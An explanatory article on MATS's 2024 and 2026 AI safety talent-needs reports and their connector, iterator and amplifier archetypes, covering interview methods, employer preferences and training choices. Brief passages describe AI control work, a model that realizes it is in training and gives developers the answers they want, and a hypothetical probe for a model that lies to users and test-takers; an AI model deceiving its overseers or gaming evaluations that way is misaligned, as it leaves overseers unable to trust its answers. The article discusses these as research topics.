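# Connectors, iterators and amplifiers: researcher archetypes in AI safety talent-needs reports

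## What are the talent-needs reports, and how were they made?

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Technical researchers test whether models can do dangerous things, study the computations inside them, and look for ways to get useful work out of models they do not fully trust. People working on policy draft standards, advise governments, and work out how one country could check that another is keeping to an agreement on AI. Many AI safety teams want to grow, but their leaders often find it hard to hire.

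Two reports from MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, address that difficulty. The first came out in May 2024 and the second in early 2026. For each, MATS staff interviewed people in the field about the kinds of colleagues they lacked. The 2024 report sorts researchers into three archetypes, idealized types that real people match only in part, and the later report uses the same three.

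### The employers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues (2024), divides the field into several categories. The first is frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The interviews concerned the safety teams inside these labs. Organizations that do little besides technical safety research are split by size, measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two half-time people count as one. Small organizations have fewer than 10 FTE and growing ones have 10 to 30. University groups are another category. Independent researchers have no employer and live on grants, so "demand" for them means what funders will pay for. The map also includes governance organizations, which work on policy, but the authors doubted that they had enough interview material on these and left them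 out of the analysis.

The size bands quickly became outdated. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (4 January 2026), Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS and a co-author of the 2024 report, said that the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling each year and Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling. An organization of 16 people that doubles once is past the top band, and the 2024 scheme has no category for a safety nonprofit of 40.

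### MATS, and why it asks

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, began as a pilot for about five people, including Kidd, who had been nominated from an introductory course on AI safety. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang deserve the credit for founding the program, and that he helped by scaling it. Fellows (MATS used to call them "scholars") work on a research project under a mentor, a senior researcher who in most cases has a job elsewhere, for instance at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the nonprofit Redwood Research. In 2024 the main research phase lasted ten weeks. For the summer of 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget and their own research manager, and said that about 75% of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months.

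Kidd put the acceptance rate of MATS's most recent round at 4 or 5%. The program had 446 alumni by January 2026 and planned for 120 fellows that summer, in Berkeley and London. By MATS's own count, 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and 10% founded an organization in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, reproduces these figures but notes that other programs may well do worse, since MATS has unusual prestige.

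MATS supplies researchers to the employers whose needs it studies. Finding out those needs is partly routine work. The duties in MATS's job advertisement *Program Talent Manager* (2026) include talking to mentors at the labs and elsewhere about what talent they need. A more formal study was needed, according to the 2024 report, because the field had grown too large for a few people to follow by intuition, and relying on intuition could lead to serious missteps. Most people also need years to acquire the skills, so MATS, whose program lasts ten weeks, does much of its work by selecting applicants who already have most of them. If its staff misjudge what employers lack, they admit the wrong people, and ten weeks of seminars can do little to correct the mistake.

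This gives MATS a good reason to want true answers, but it also puts MATS close to the people who gave them. The interviewees for the 2024 report included funders, and the report thanks several funders of MATS, including Open Philanthropy. Because the interviewees were anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the funders thanked were also interviewed.

### Is the field short of leaders?

People in AI safety often said that the field mainly lacked research leadership, and the 2024 project started from that claim. If it is true, another fifty capable junior researchers would find nobody to direct them, and MATS, as a training program, should look for future leaders.

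Early in the investigation, yams and colleagues concluded that the claim was only partly accurate. It applied mostly to mid-sized organizations whose leaders had run out of time. Even there, the missing skill was more often managing and communicating than having deep new ideas about the problem. Smaller organizations mostly did not have this problem because they tend to form around a founder's vision or find senior advisers early, which gives them plenty of ideas to work on.

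"Leadership" in the original claim covered two abilities that the archetypes separate: deciding what a team should work on, and keeping the team working well. A connector links theory to experiments and starts new research agendas, lines of work that can occupy a team for years. An iterator advances an existing agenda through many fast, well-chosen experiments. An amplifier understands the technical work but contributes mainly by managing, coordinating and communicating.

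### The 2024 interviews

yams and Carson Jones did most of the work on the first report, while Kidd scoped, managed and edited it and McKenna Fitzgerald advised. The team held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each between 30 and 120 minutes long. The authors attribute no view to any person or organization. They describe what they present as "a collective, distilled consensus" that they thought it valuable and responsible to share. The report went up on 24 May 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, under the slightly different title *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*.

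A consensus is hard to check from outside. The report's central table has lines of the form "X > Y", meaning that a given kind of employer prioritizes X over Y. The report does not give the number of interviewees who supported each line, disagreed with it, or declined to talk. The support may be thin. If the 31 interviews had been split evenly across the five categories analyzed (labs, small organizations, growing ones, academia, independent research), each category would rest on about six. The real figure is probably lower for some categories, because several of the 31 interviewees belong to none of the five.

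MATS published no list of its interview questions, but it does quote one: "Could your org benefit from another 'big ideas' guy?" This is a loaded way to ask about connectors, and readers can't tell whether it was typical. According to Kidd, the team compiled its interview notes into the three archetypes, so each line in the table is MATS's interpretation of what an interviewee said they needed, not necessarily a ranking the interviewee gave.

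*Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* states two limits on its findings. Its ordering holds only for the time of the interviews, because interviewees' predictions about future needs did not consistently agree. It also covers only technical AI safety, defined as research on current and future technology, with a preference for theory strongly grounded in experiment. One commenter objected to the word "technical", since theoretical mathematics is highly technical with or without experiments, and said the report really meant "prosaic" or "on-paradigm" work, which is work on the kind of AI that companies build today. The objection to the label seems right. The scope also matters for the results, since an investigation that excludes most pure theory will include fewer views from the people most likely to want theorists.

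### The 2025 interviews

For the follow-up, John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews in the fourth quarter of 2025, analyzed them and wrote the report, with guidance and editing from Kidd. MATS presents it as an update to the 2024 work. The report probably appeared between early January and late April 2026. On the podcast episode of 4 January, Kidd said that MATS had since repeated the exercise for governance and that listeners should expect the result to "drop soon". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which is based on material collected in late April, discusses Teichman's findings.

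Teichman spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders, typically people who led a team or program or had founded an organization. MATS chose the organizations based on its own understanding of the field, aiming for a range of labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. This was a reasonable way to get breadth from 23 conversations, but it excluded any organization that MATS did not know or did not consider part of the field.

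He describes his method more frankly than the 2024 report describes its own, calling his report a synthesis of interview impressions and "not a quantitative study". Neither report gives counts or a response rate. He extended the interviews to policy and governance roles, but warns that his observations about governance rest on fewer interviews.

Differences between the two reports are weak evidence of a trend, because different people asked the questions, the mix of interviewees changed, and the scope grew to include governance. Any of these could shift the answers even if the field had not changed. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not expressly assessed it, though his impression was that the archetypes were still sound. There is better evidence for changes that Teichman's interviewees themselves describe or expect, because it does not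 depend on comparing the two samples.

### Who were the 31?

The 2024 report and Kidd's later account of it describe the sample differently. In the report, yams and colleagues wrote that the prominent people they had interviewed included funders, strategists, social scientists and policy specialists, as well as senior researchers and heads of organizations. More than a year and a half later, Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had surveyed 31 "lab leads and hiring managers", who were the most senior safety people it could get at every AI safety organization it could find that was hiring at the time.

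The two descriptions overlap, since the most senior safety person at a small nonprofit may well be a researcher, its leader and its hiring manager. But a social scientist or strategist need not be hiring anyone, and a funder hires grantees at most. Kidd's version also implies something close to a census of hiring organizations, which is not in the 2024 text. He managed the project, so his memory carries some weight, but he was speaking off the cuff. The written description is safer to rely on because the people who did the work wrote it at the time.

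The difference between managers and strategists matters because the reports make claims about what employers want. A manager with a budget and an open post can report a need that the organization is prepared to pay for. A strategist who thinks the field has too many people of one sort is giving an opinion about the field, which might be wiser than the manager's view but isn't evidence of what employers want. When a report combines the two into one consensus, readers can't separate them. The claims also reach people choosing careers, because the careers organization 80,000 Hours spoke to Kidd for *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) and passed on his picture of hiring.

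The problem is more serious for some categories than others. For frontier labs, the 2024 report gives the views of interviewees "currently working at" the labs, which is close to what an employer wants, though working at a lab is not the same as hiring for it. For small organizations, it cites researchers who worked at or ran them. The link is much looser for independent research. Funders said in interviews that they would rather see proposals on a few established directions than a spread of speculative new ones, and the table's entry is a guess, though a sensible one, about which archetype they would therefore favor.

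Other reports have used designs that avoid this problem. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws only on hiring managers, though only a few of them. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) uses postings from the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026 instead of interviews. Postings can be counted, and an interviewer's phrasing can't influence them. However, they cover only advertised jobs, so they miss any that a founder fills by calling a former colleague, and they describe skills rather than archetypes.

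## What are connectors, iterators and amplifiers?

Before MATS described its archetypes, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Rohin Shah had separated research leads from research contributors, and John Wentworth had separated theorists, experimentalists and "distillators", who rewrite difficult work so that others can use it. yams and colleagues acknowledged these schemes but thought their own was more useful for understanding which jobs and grants were on offer. The researchers they name are illustrations, since few people fit one archetype purely.

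### Connectors

A connector turns theory into experiments that other people can run. Theory in AI safety is mostly argument about systems that nobody has built yet, such as how they might develop harmful goals or what might keep them in check. Experiments need a model that exists, and it is seldom clear from these arguments which test to run on one, so a connector needs the skill to find that test.

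yams and colleagues named Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner as examples. Christiano made an early case for studying the safety of AI built with existing methods, the "prosaic" work that a critic accused the 2024 report of favoring. Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, works on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. The worry behind control comes from theory, but researchers can test safeguards now by having one team play the hostile model while another defends.

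Hubinger and Turner have offered competing accounts of what training does to a model. Hubinger's work describes how training, which is a search for a model that performs well, could produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal its developers did not intend. Such a model might realize that it was in training and give the answers the developers wanted. Turner's shard theory describes a bundle of habits that particular contexts trigger. Kidd discussed both accounts on The Cognitive Revolution and thought that current systems look more like the bundle of habits, though he did not rule out that later ones would acquire long-run goals. Each account suggests different things to look for inside a model, so connectors matter even to people who never write theory.

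Connectors choose work by reasoning from a model of the problem. According to yams and colleagues, they use theoretical insight to decide which experiments and agendas deserve attention, and give less weight to momentary hunches or to what everyone else is excited about. Most can also design and run experiments. Connectors spend most of their time reading, arguing with other researchers, and writing threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm would come about. They produce new agendas and often new organizations. Kidd said that connectors have typically founded and now lead an AI safety organization.

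In its report on the late-2025 interviews, MATS describes connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms. This description drops the link between theory and experiment that gave connectors their name. The 2024 definition seems better because a person can invent a paradigm that nobody knows how to test.

### Iterators

An iterator makes progress on an existing agenda by picking a question, running the smallest experiment that bears on it, and using the result to choose the next experiment. Iterators differ mainly in how much they learn per week.

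yams and colleagues divide iterators, alone among the archetypes, into experienced and inexperienced. Beginners may work on something simply because they have heard that it is useful, and plenty of easy results are there for them to find. Experienced iterators make strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out and know what they will run the moment their computing hardware is free. They can act on a finding without first working it up into a formal theory.

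The report's main example of an iterator is Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whom it describes as prioritizing well and wasting little time between tasks. This fits his account in *How I select alignment research projects* of how he came to work on situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. He saw an interesting result, thought he could make progress, and went ahead without spending half a day reading what others had thought about the topic. The interviewer, Henry Sleight, wondered whether this works because Perez has good intuitions about alignment, in which case it might be bad advice for other people. Perez said that was fair. One commenter wrote, more harshly, that Perez was not a model of how to choose good projects. Both reactions are about his choice of question, where one would expect a pure iterator to be weakest.

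By contrast, iterators deliberately work on their speed. Perez has advised researchers to test an idea in the quickest way possible before starting a large training run, and he thinks this can yield ten times as much information in the same period. Hughes and Perez write in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* that Perez puts 70% of the weight on "getting ideas to work quickly" when he judges collaborators. They also released two code repositories to help others run experiments faster.

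The other iterators named in the 2024 report are Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, both known for interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety. Kidd later qualified the label for Hendrycks, saying that he "maybe crosses some boundaries".

In Kidd's use of the words, an engineer carries out a task, while an iterator has strong research taste (judgment about which questions and experiments are worth the time) and decides what to try next. When Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, summed iterators up as essentially machine learning engineers, Kidd corrected him: "Scientists and engineers, yeah." Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, that he counts himself as an iterator because of his doctorate in quantum physics. He took established theories, came up with new hypotheses within them, and tested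 those in new ways, but he did not invent a new way of doing physics.

Haimes raised the issue because a friend had told him that the field was training "paralegals, not lawyers", meaning people who speed up the work of those with ideas but never start a line of research. Kidd answered that this misdescribes iterators. He said that even applicants to Nanda's part of MATS come up with original hypotheses during a ten-hour test project.

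Haimes then explained that he was worried because he had worked with one or two MATS alumni who were technically strong but could not take a hypothesis rigorously through testing and analysis. Kidd replied that MATS sometimes gets selection wrong. One or two people are not much evidence about a program with hundreds of alumni, but the exchange shows that "iterator" can mean either someone who meets a certain standard or anyone given the label. By Kidd's standard, an iterator is nothing like a paralegal, but neither man had data on whether most people given the label meet that standard. MATS added to the confusion in its later report by describing iterators as researchers who quickly execute experiments and implement ideas on established agendas, a description that could also fit the friend's paralegal.

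### Amplifiers

An amplifier makes other people's research go better. yams and colleagues define amplifiers as people who have enough context, competence and technical ability to be useful researchers, but whose main talent is for communicating and for managing people and projects. They rarely come up with the research ideas. They may run programs that serve the whole field, as most of the staff at MATS do, or act as lieutenant to someone with stronger research taste. yams and colleagues call their effect multiplicative because it depends on how good the people around them are.

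Kidd says the closest job in the technology industry is the technical program manager, who coordinates a project across engineers or teams. Program managers on a software team may write little code, but they will struggle if they cannot code at all, because they have to understand what the engineers are doing.

Kidd describes amplifiers as plural, liminal and relational. They are "plural" because they do many things, perhaps management, communications and strategy in the same week. They are "liminal" because they stand between two kinds of job. Unlike most people in human resources, they can follow a research paper, but they do not spend their days studying the inside of a language model as researchers do. They are "relational" because they get results through other people, for example by helping a colleague finish a paper.

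Organizations divide this work differently. Kidd said that Google has separate research managers and people managers, and that MATS tries to do something similar. The mentor guides the research, and a MATS research manager helps the fellow with everything else, such as planning a career, meeting the right people, and finding someone who can solve a particular problem.

#### Amplifiers and operations staff

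Haimes suggested that amplifiers should apply for more operations jobs, and that the low status of those jobs puts them off. He and a colleague had both seen people look disappointed on hearing that someone works in operations. Kidd agreed that this happens and disliked it, but he thought amplifier and operations roles were quite different. In his view, people in the effective altruism movement, which has ties to much of the AI safety field, have for years mistakenly called everything outside research "operations".

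Research managers at MATS mostly come from academia, AI safety research or data science, and a few were product managers. Operations staff have mostly done operations at other companies, and some have founded companies. Many of the operations staff read machine learning papers for fun, but they typically lack the research or engineering experience of a technical program manager. MATS has no trouble attracting people to operations. Kidd said it had recently hired about 2 to 3% of applicants.

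An organization that needs an amplifier but advertises for "operations" will probably attract many applicants well suited to a different job, and a former researcher who likes managing people may skip the advertisement.

#### How much research experience does an amplifier need?

MATS is less consistent about how much technical ability amplifiers need. Its 2024 definition requires enough ability to be useful as a researcher. Later in the same report, MATS says that amplifiers usually occupy non-technical roles and often have "non-zero technical experience", which is a much lower requirement. Kidd told Haimes that technical skills are harder to learn on the job than operations skills, so most amplifiers are former researchers, often people who burned out on research, as he did. But he also said that plenty of great amplifiers never did a PhD or a technical master's degree, and that some may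 have a technical co-founder instead.

80,000 Hours, drawing on its conversation with Kidd, went further and told readers that they often don't need to be great researchers to be great research managers, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. An executive coach who has never run an experiment does not meet the 2024 definition of an amplifier. The two accounts probably differ because people use the word for jobs that need different amounts of technical depth. A manager who has to judge whether a stalled experiment is worth saving needs to have run experiments, but one who helps a researcher plan the month may not.

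### One interpretability project

Suppose a team of one connector, five iterators and one amplifier wants to find out whether a chat model carries some internal sign that it is lying. In a reply to a reader, yams guessed that a team with this mix, working on interpretability, would get more done than thirty iterators. The guess came from months of interviewing, and yams offered no measurements to support it.

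The connector starts with a concern about deception. A model that deceives its users would also give reassuring answers to test questions, so researchers need evidence that does not depend on what the model tells them. The connector predicts that if the model tracks which statements are true, some pattern in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) should separate true statements from false ones, and the same pattern should appear when the model has a reason to lie. The connector also specifies that a detector that works on trivia but fails on lies told for a purpose would refute the idea.

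An iterator writes 400 short statements, half of them false, and records a model's activations as it processes them. She trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether each statement is true or false. By evening it is right 95% of the time on statements it has not seen. She finds this suspicious because the false statements may simply contain odder combinations of words. The next morning she adds "not" to every statement, which reverses its truth but leaves most of the wording alone. Accuracy falls to 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the probe has mostly been relying on the wording. She writes better statements and tries again, going through a dozen versions in two weeks.

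Meanwhile, the four other iterators are running their own variants. The amplifier notices that two of them are using different versions of the chat model, so their results can't be compared, and gets the team to settle on one model and one shared set of test statements. One researcher has lost eight days to a bug that a colleague fixed last month, so the amplifier gets the two of them to talk. The amplifier also notices that everybody is waiting for examples of the model lying for a purpose, but nobody has agreed to make them. This work doesn't require original ideas about deception, but it does require enough understanding to see why the model versions matter and why the missing examples are the important ones.

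Without the connector, the iterators could easily spend six months raising the probe's accuracy on trivia from 95% to 99%. The work would look productive and might get published, but nobody would have checked whether the probe detects the kind of lie that motivated the project. Without iterators, the connector would have a good argument and perhaps one experiment showing 95% accuracy, and someone outside the team would discover the problem with the wording.

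Lacking an amplifier hurts a larger team more. On a team of three, the connector can coordinate the work over lunch. On a team of seven, coordinating takes up much of the connector's week and leaves less time to think about deception. If nobody does it, the team ends up with five sets of results that don't fit together.

The division of labor is usually less clear than in this example. A good iterator would probably have asked for the purposeful lies without being told to, and Kidd thinks some people, including Turner, are great at both kinds of research.

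### How does MATS spot and develop each type?

#### Connectors

Connectors are the hardest to spot early. yams and colleagues wrote that people often recognize a connector only once the person is contributing to the field, or at least regularly talking with people who do. A few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence or a good score on CodeSignal, a timed online coding test, would be enough to identify one, but most disagreed. The most widely supported method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks.

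This takes a lot of time from experts, who have little to spare. One interviewee argued that it would still be cheaper and more accurate than tests, and that MATS should interview every applicant who passes a first screen if it wanted connectors. Some MATS mentors already interviewed more than 10% of their applicants and relied mainly on those interviews to choose.

Developing a connector also takes a long time, and interviewees said that study and experiments are not enough. Connectors read widely and have a network of people who regularly argue with them. These arguments matter because connectors are more likely than iterators to anchor on an early idea, and many of them build theories about superintelligent systems that no current experiment can correct. A connector who clings to such a theory without making it understandable to others can be rejected repeatedly, which slows their learning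 and limits their influence. MATS thought that connectors might also benefit from working on their social skills, including the willingness to compromise.

yams and colleagues concluded that people get better at reasoning about AI safety by reasoning about AI safety, which makes it nearly impossible to hire connectors for the field from outside it. Shlegeris seems to see it a little differently. Kidd once asked him how he would make more people like himself, and he suggested textbooks on game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology, because that is where he finds ideas. By his account, some of the training happens a long way from AI safety. Kidd pointed out that Shlegeris's own MATS fellows do not follow this program, and that he typically trains iterators.

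#### Iterators

According to yams and colleagues, iterators have almost always proved themselves in another field, often as fast and productive engineers in industry or academia, but those from outside AI safety can need six months or more of extra training. After that, they improve by running many experiments and by following the field's debates, which helps them judge what is worth trying. Their main practical advantage is that they are useful throughout. Even an inexperienced iterator can help a team with a large experimental workload almost at once, whereas a would-be connector may produce nothing of value for a long time. Some iterators develop slowly and some never lead a team, yams and colleagues add.

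The 2024 report also gives two rules for comparing iterators. If two postdocs have spent equally long in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of similar quality is the better iterator. If two people get the same score on CodeSignal, the one who finished faster is the stronger iterator.

These rules claim too much. A commenter objected that two good papers can differ tenfold in the work they took, that some well-chosen projects fail and produce no paper, and that some researchers are skilled mainly at getting their names onto papers. The commenter also wrote that timed coding tests mostly show that a person has practiced a small set of patterns, and that they reward speed, whereas senior engineers also care whether code is readable and easy to maintain. MATS replied that it basically agreed and did not want to rely too heavily on test scores or publication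 counts.

Later data support the objection, though less strongly than it first appears. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that test scores predicted admission to the eighth MATS cohort fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.77. This means that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 77% of the time. Among admitted fellows, however, scores had roughly zero correlation with mentors' ratings of their work.

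The second figure covers only admitted fellows. If admission favored high scorers, the fellows' scores were fairly close together, and a test can look worthless within a narrow range of scores even when it separates strong applicants from weak ones in the full pool. So the result does not show that MATS should drop the test, but it does count against using the test for fine distinctions, such as ranking two people with equal scores by how many minutes they took.

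Kidd prefers tasks that resemble the job. In Nanda's test, applicants spend ten hours on an interpretability question, using AI tools if they like, and present what they find. Kidd thinks it is extremely good at picking out strong people. Other mentors find such a test too hard to run, so their applicants go through CV review and CodeSignal. Kidd called this process less specific than ideal but no worse than the rest of the industry's.

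Several months of research may not show whether someone has the judgment Kidd expects of an iterator. MATS's later interviewees said three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Research taste is also hard to teach. Kidd has read a lot about how to build it and found no solid method. His best answer is to form a hypothesis, test it, find out why it was wrong, and repeat this many times. Halfway through the program, MATS has fellows write a research plan explaining which danger their work addresses and how the work would help. Apart from the mentor's opinion, a good plan is the main thing that gets a fellow into the extension.

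#### Amplifiers

An amplifier's CV can be hard to interpret because it often covers several unrelated jobs. According to yams and colleagues, management experience is one strong sign. They also describe great amplifiers as people who do whatever most needs doing, whether or not anyone admires it, and who anticipate what an organization will need next.

Amplifiers develop much as managers do anywhere, by taking on more responsibility as they get better. Business courses or management coaching may help. The report suggests learning about the field through an introductory AI safety course or, for the more ambitious, ARENA, a technical training program. Since ordinary workplaces teach most of the skills amplifiers need, yams and colleagues thought there was a good supply of potential amplifiers outside AI safety and that the field's programs might not need to train them. Employers often hired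 amplifiers with little previous contact with the field.

Kidd later sounded less relaxed, telling Haimes that the field has no good process for training amplifiers. He said such a process might look radically different from a research fellowship because its output would be people who had benefited rather than papers. Haimes added that feedback on amplifiers' work is slow and hard to interpret. A researcher learns within days that an experiment has failed, but a manager may take a year to find out that a piece of advice was bad.

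All these accounts of how people develop come from interviews and from MATS's own experience, and nobody has compared fellows with similar people who did not attend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs including MATS, argues that the field funds training on a large scale without knowing whether it works. MATS would find this especially hard to learn from its alumni because, as Kidd said, it picks the best applicants, not the ones it could improve most. A MATS iterator's later success is therefore weak evidence about what made that person an iterator.

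### What did MATS decide to do for its own fellows?

In 2024, yams and colleagues concluded that MATS should weight each cohort toward iterators, avoid choices that might select strongly against amplifiers, and give connectors a good environment to develop in.

MATS justified the weight it gave to iterators by saying that they are comparatively easy to identify, train and place in existing organizations. It added that an iterator with enough experience will often do well in a connector's job. If so, this weakens its picture of connectors as people who need their own long apprenticeship in debate, since some could become connectors by running experiments for several years. MATS did not say how often this happens.

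The policy on amplifiers is weaker. MATS promised only not to screen them out, on the grounds that employers wanted them and existing efforts to recruit or train them were falling short. Accidental bias against amplifiers is hard to avoid, because coding tests and research records, which are sensible criteria for choosing iterators, will favor iterators over equally able people whose strength is management. Kidd told Haimes that relatively few MATS alumni have gone into amplifier roles, though Claire Short, a former fellow, became a MATS research manager and founded Athena, a mentorship program for women. He also said he was writing an article on what training for amplifiers might look like.

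MATS wanted to be less like a bootcamp and more like a residency for connectors. The authors argued that connectors need frequent contact with good researchers and get little from standard lessons. Experience with fellows in general also supported this change. Fellows in the third cohort, who had to attend seminars, rated them lower on average than fellows in the fourth and fifth, for whom they were optional. The fifth cohort had far fewer seminars than the fourth, with better attendance and higher ratings, although MATS had also kept its best speakers for the fifth. MATS had already decided to offer fewer sessions.

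The 2024 report also warns that judging connectors heavily on their short-term output does them a disservice. MATS can follow this advice inside the program, and it gives fellows' research plans some credit for reasoning about dangers, which should suit connectors. But Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that for fellows who leave without a great piece of finished work, having attended MATS is often not enough on the job market. A connector who spends ten weeks reading and arguing, as the report recommends, may well leave without such work.

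## Which archetypes did employers say they lacked in 2024?

Most employers in the 2024 interviews wanted iterators, and organizations that had grown to around 20 people wanted amplifiers. Very few wanted connectors. yams and colleagues summarized the answers in four comparisons.

| Employer | What it put first |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators over amplifiers |
| Technical safety organizations under 10 FTE | Iterators over machine learning engineers |
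| Technical safety organizations of 10 to 30 FTE | Amplifiers over iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators over connectors |

Each line of the table compares only two kinds of worker, and the pair changes from line to line, so the table alone doesn't show how labs rated connectors or how small organizations rated amplifiers. Connectors appear only in the line for independent researchers, who have no employer. The surrounding text fills most of these gaps and gives the reasons.

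### Frontier labs

Interviewees who worked at labs were most excited about hiring experienced iterators with a strong background in machine learning. Their teams had a large backlog of experiments to run, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. A newcomer can run an experiment that a colleague has designed, but experience matters more in designing one. For example, to learn whether its safety tests still work on a model that can tell it is in a test, a team has to choose a model, find a way to vary how much it knows, and decide what to measure. An experienced iterator can do all of that, and can move from one result to the next without stopping to formalize each one.

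Almost every lab job also demanded very strong software skills. yams and colleagues warned that many developers risk being overwhelmed when they first work in a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Strong developers also become more valuable over time, because nearly all of a lab's work uses in-house code, and good code is easier to extend. An academic who writes short scripts quickly might therefore be a good iterator but still fail a lab's interview.

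A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented on the report by yams and colleagues, disputing what it said about labs. According to Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) in *Circuits Updates*, the team had 17 people in April 2024, when there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in this kind of interpretability worldwide. It had hired 10 people during 2023 and expected to keep growing. The commenter quoted the team's hiring notice, in which the team called managers the most important role it was trying to fill. The team expected a shortage of management capacity to limit its growth, and it had struggled to find candidates who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and projects, and cared about the team's agenda. According to Anthropic's advertisement, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, the new manager would support "a team of expert researchers and engineers",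 which is close to the definition of an amplifier.

yams replied that the comment concerned a single organization and did not conflict with the findings. That is fair, since one team cannot refute a summary of several labs. But only a few frontier labs exist, and this team held about a third of the jobs in its subfield, so it is a large exception.

The exception, a team of 17, falls within the 10 to 30 band, where the report puts amplifiers first. Perhaps the need for managers depends on a team's size and how fast it has grown, and is weaker in a team of five at the same lab. If so, some of a lab's safety teams could hire like small nonprofits and others like growing ones, and a single line for the lab would average them. Kidd later told Haimes that larger companies want amplifiers almost as much as iterators, so the lab line may obscure a near tie.

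### Organizations with fewer than 10 people

Small organizations wanted iterators with some experience, though not necessarily a lot. Most of these organizations were founded by a connector to pursue their own idea. A second connector would probably bring another idea, and a staff of six can't pursue both well. Kidd told Haimes that the connectors he knows who run organizations say they already have more ideas than they can use and need people to carry them out. These founders are talking about their own ideas, so their answer helps explain whom they hire but is weaker evidence that the ideas are good.

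Small organizations had little need for amplifiers either. They are usually short of money, and their founders tend to have the people skills to run the group themselves. In a group of six, a full-time manager would take up about a sixth of the payroll to coordinate five people who probably talk every day.

Neither of these reasons explains why the table compares iterators, an archetype, with machine learning engineers, a job title. yams and colleagues said they would use both kinds of label side by side, but never explained why small organizations preferred iterators to engineers. Kidd's later distinction suggests a reason. If an engineer carries out tasks and an iterator decides what to try next, a busy founder would rather have the iterator, who needs less direction.

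The boundary between engineers and iterators isn't fixed. The Anthropic commenter also thought the report undervalued research engineers, and said that a recent paper by the interpretability team would have been impossible without them. yams answered that research engineering is mostly an iterator's job, with somewhat different technical requirements. So if two founders wanted the same kind of hire, but one asked for an engineer and the other for an iterator, the table would show them as having different preferences. The text would have better supported a line ranking iterators above connectors and amplifiers.

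### Organizations of 10 to 30 people

Once the organizations in the sample approached 20 FTE, they strongly needed amplifiers to help manage people, projects and research. Coordination gets harder faster than staff grows, because five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while 20 people form 190. At that size, a founder can no longer follow every colleague's experiments.

The need appeared at around 20 people, in the middle of the table's band, so the line probably fits the upper half of the band better than the lower half. An organization of 11 may still hire much like one of nine.

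These employers did not need amplifiers to have a connector's vision or an iterator's speed, although either would help. Several had been looking for an amplifier with strong research taste and a vision of their own, but found that such people tended to be worse at collaborative skills such as compromise. People with strong opinions about strategy also seemed less likely to cooperate with the leadership. The job required compromise, and the existing leaders could supply the vision, so these employers gave priority to candidates with good soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety.

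That is a sensible way to fill the post, but it is weak evidence that taste and cooperativeness conflict. Someone with firm views on what a team should study will look stubborn in an organization whose founder has already decided, but might be easy to work with elsewhere.

### Independent researchers, academics and governance groups

Funders told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants, so the line for independent research does not describe a shortage of people. The funders preferred proposals on established directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals or the agendas of MATS mentors, and yams and colleagues inferred from this that funders would favor iterators.

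An established agenda can also need a connector, for example when its central claim has no good test. MATS also had an interest in the answer, because its fellows work on its mentors' agendas. Nothing suggests that this distorted what funders said, but the entry depends more on MATS's interpretation than the others do.

The table has no line for academia. Academic representatives also mainly wanted iterators, but they rated connectors more highly than labs and small organizations did. Labs and most small safety organizations work on transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. University researchers have a much longer literature to draw on and treat the transformer as one approach among several, so they value work that relates transformers to older concepts in artificial intelligence above work that only solves a problem peculiar to transformers. Relating transformers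 to older ideas suits connectors, and a university could therefore be keen on a candidate whom a small nonprofit would turn down.

Governance groups were left out for lack of data, so demand for amplifiers may have been higher than it appears. After its later interviews, MATS wrote that demand for amplifiers was growing, especially in governance and policy.

### What should a training program do about it?

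A training program cannot decide where to put its effort from employers' wishes alone. If the rest of the world already produces many workers of a certain kind, the program might do better to recruit them than to train more. yams and colleagues therefore used a framework popular among effective altruists for comparing problems, which considers impact (how much success would matter), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing). They applied it to the general labor market, and then to AI safety.

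Connectors have great impact in the general labor market because they disrupt whole fields and industries. But nobody has a formula for finding or producing them, so training for them is hard and highly neglected. Iterators are also valuable. Universities, laboratories and bootcamps train many of them, but don't always teach the combination of research judgment and coding speed that AI safety jobs require. Amplifiers are the easiest to produce because business courses and ordinary jobs already teach most of what they need.

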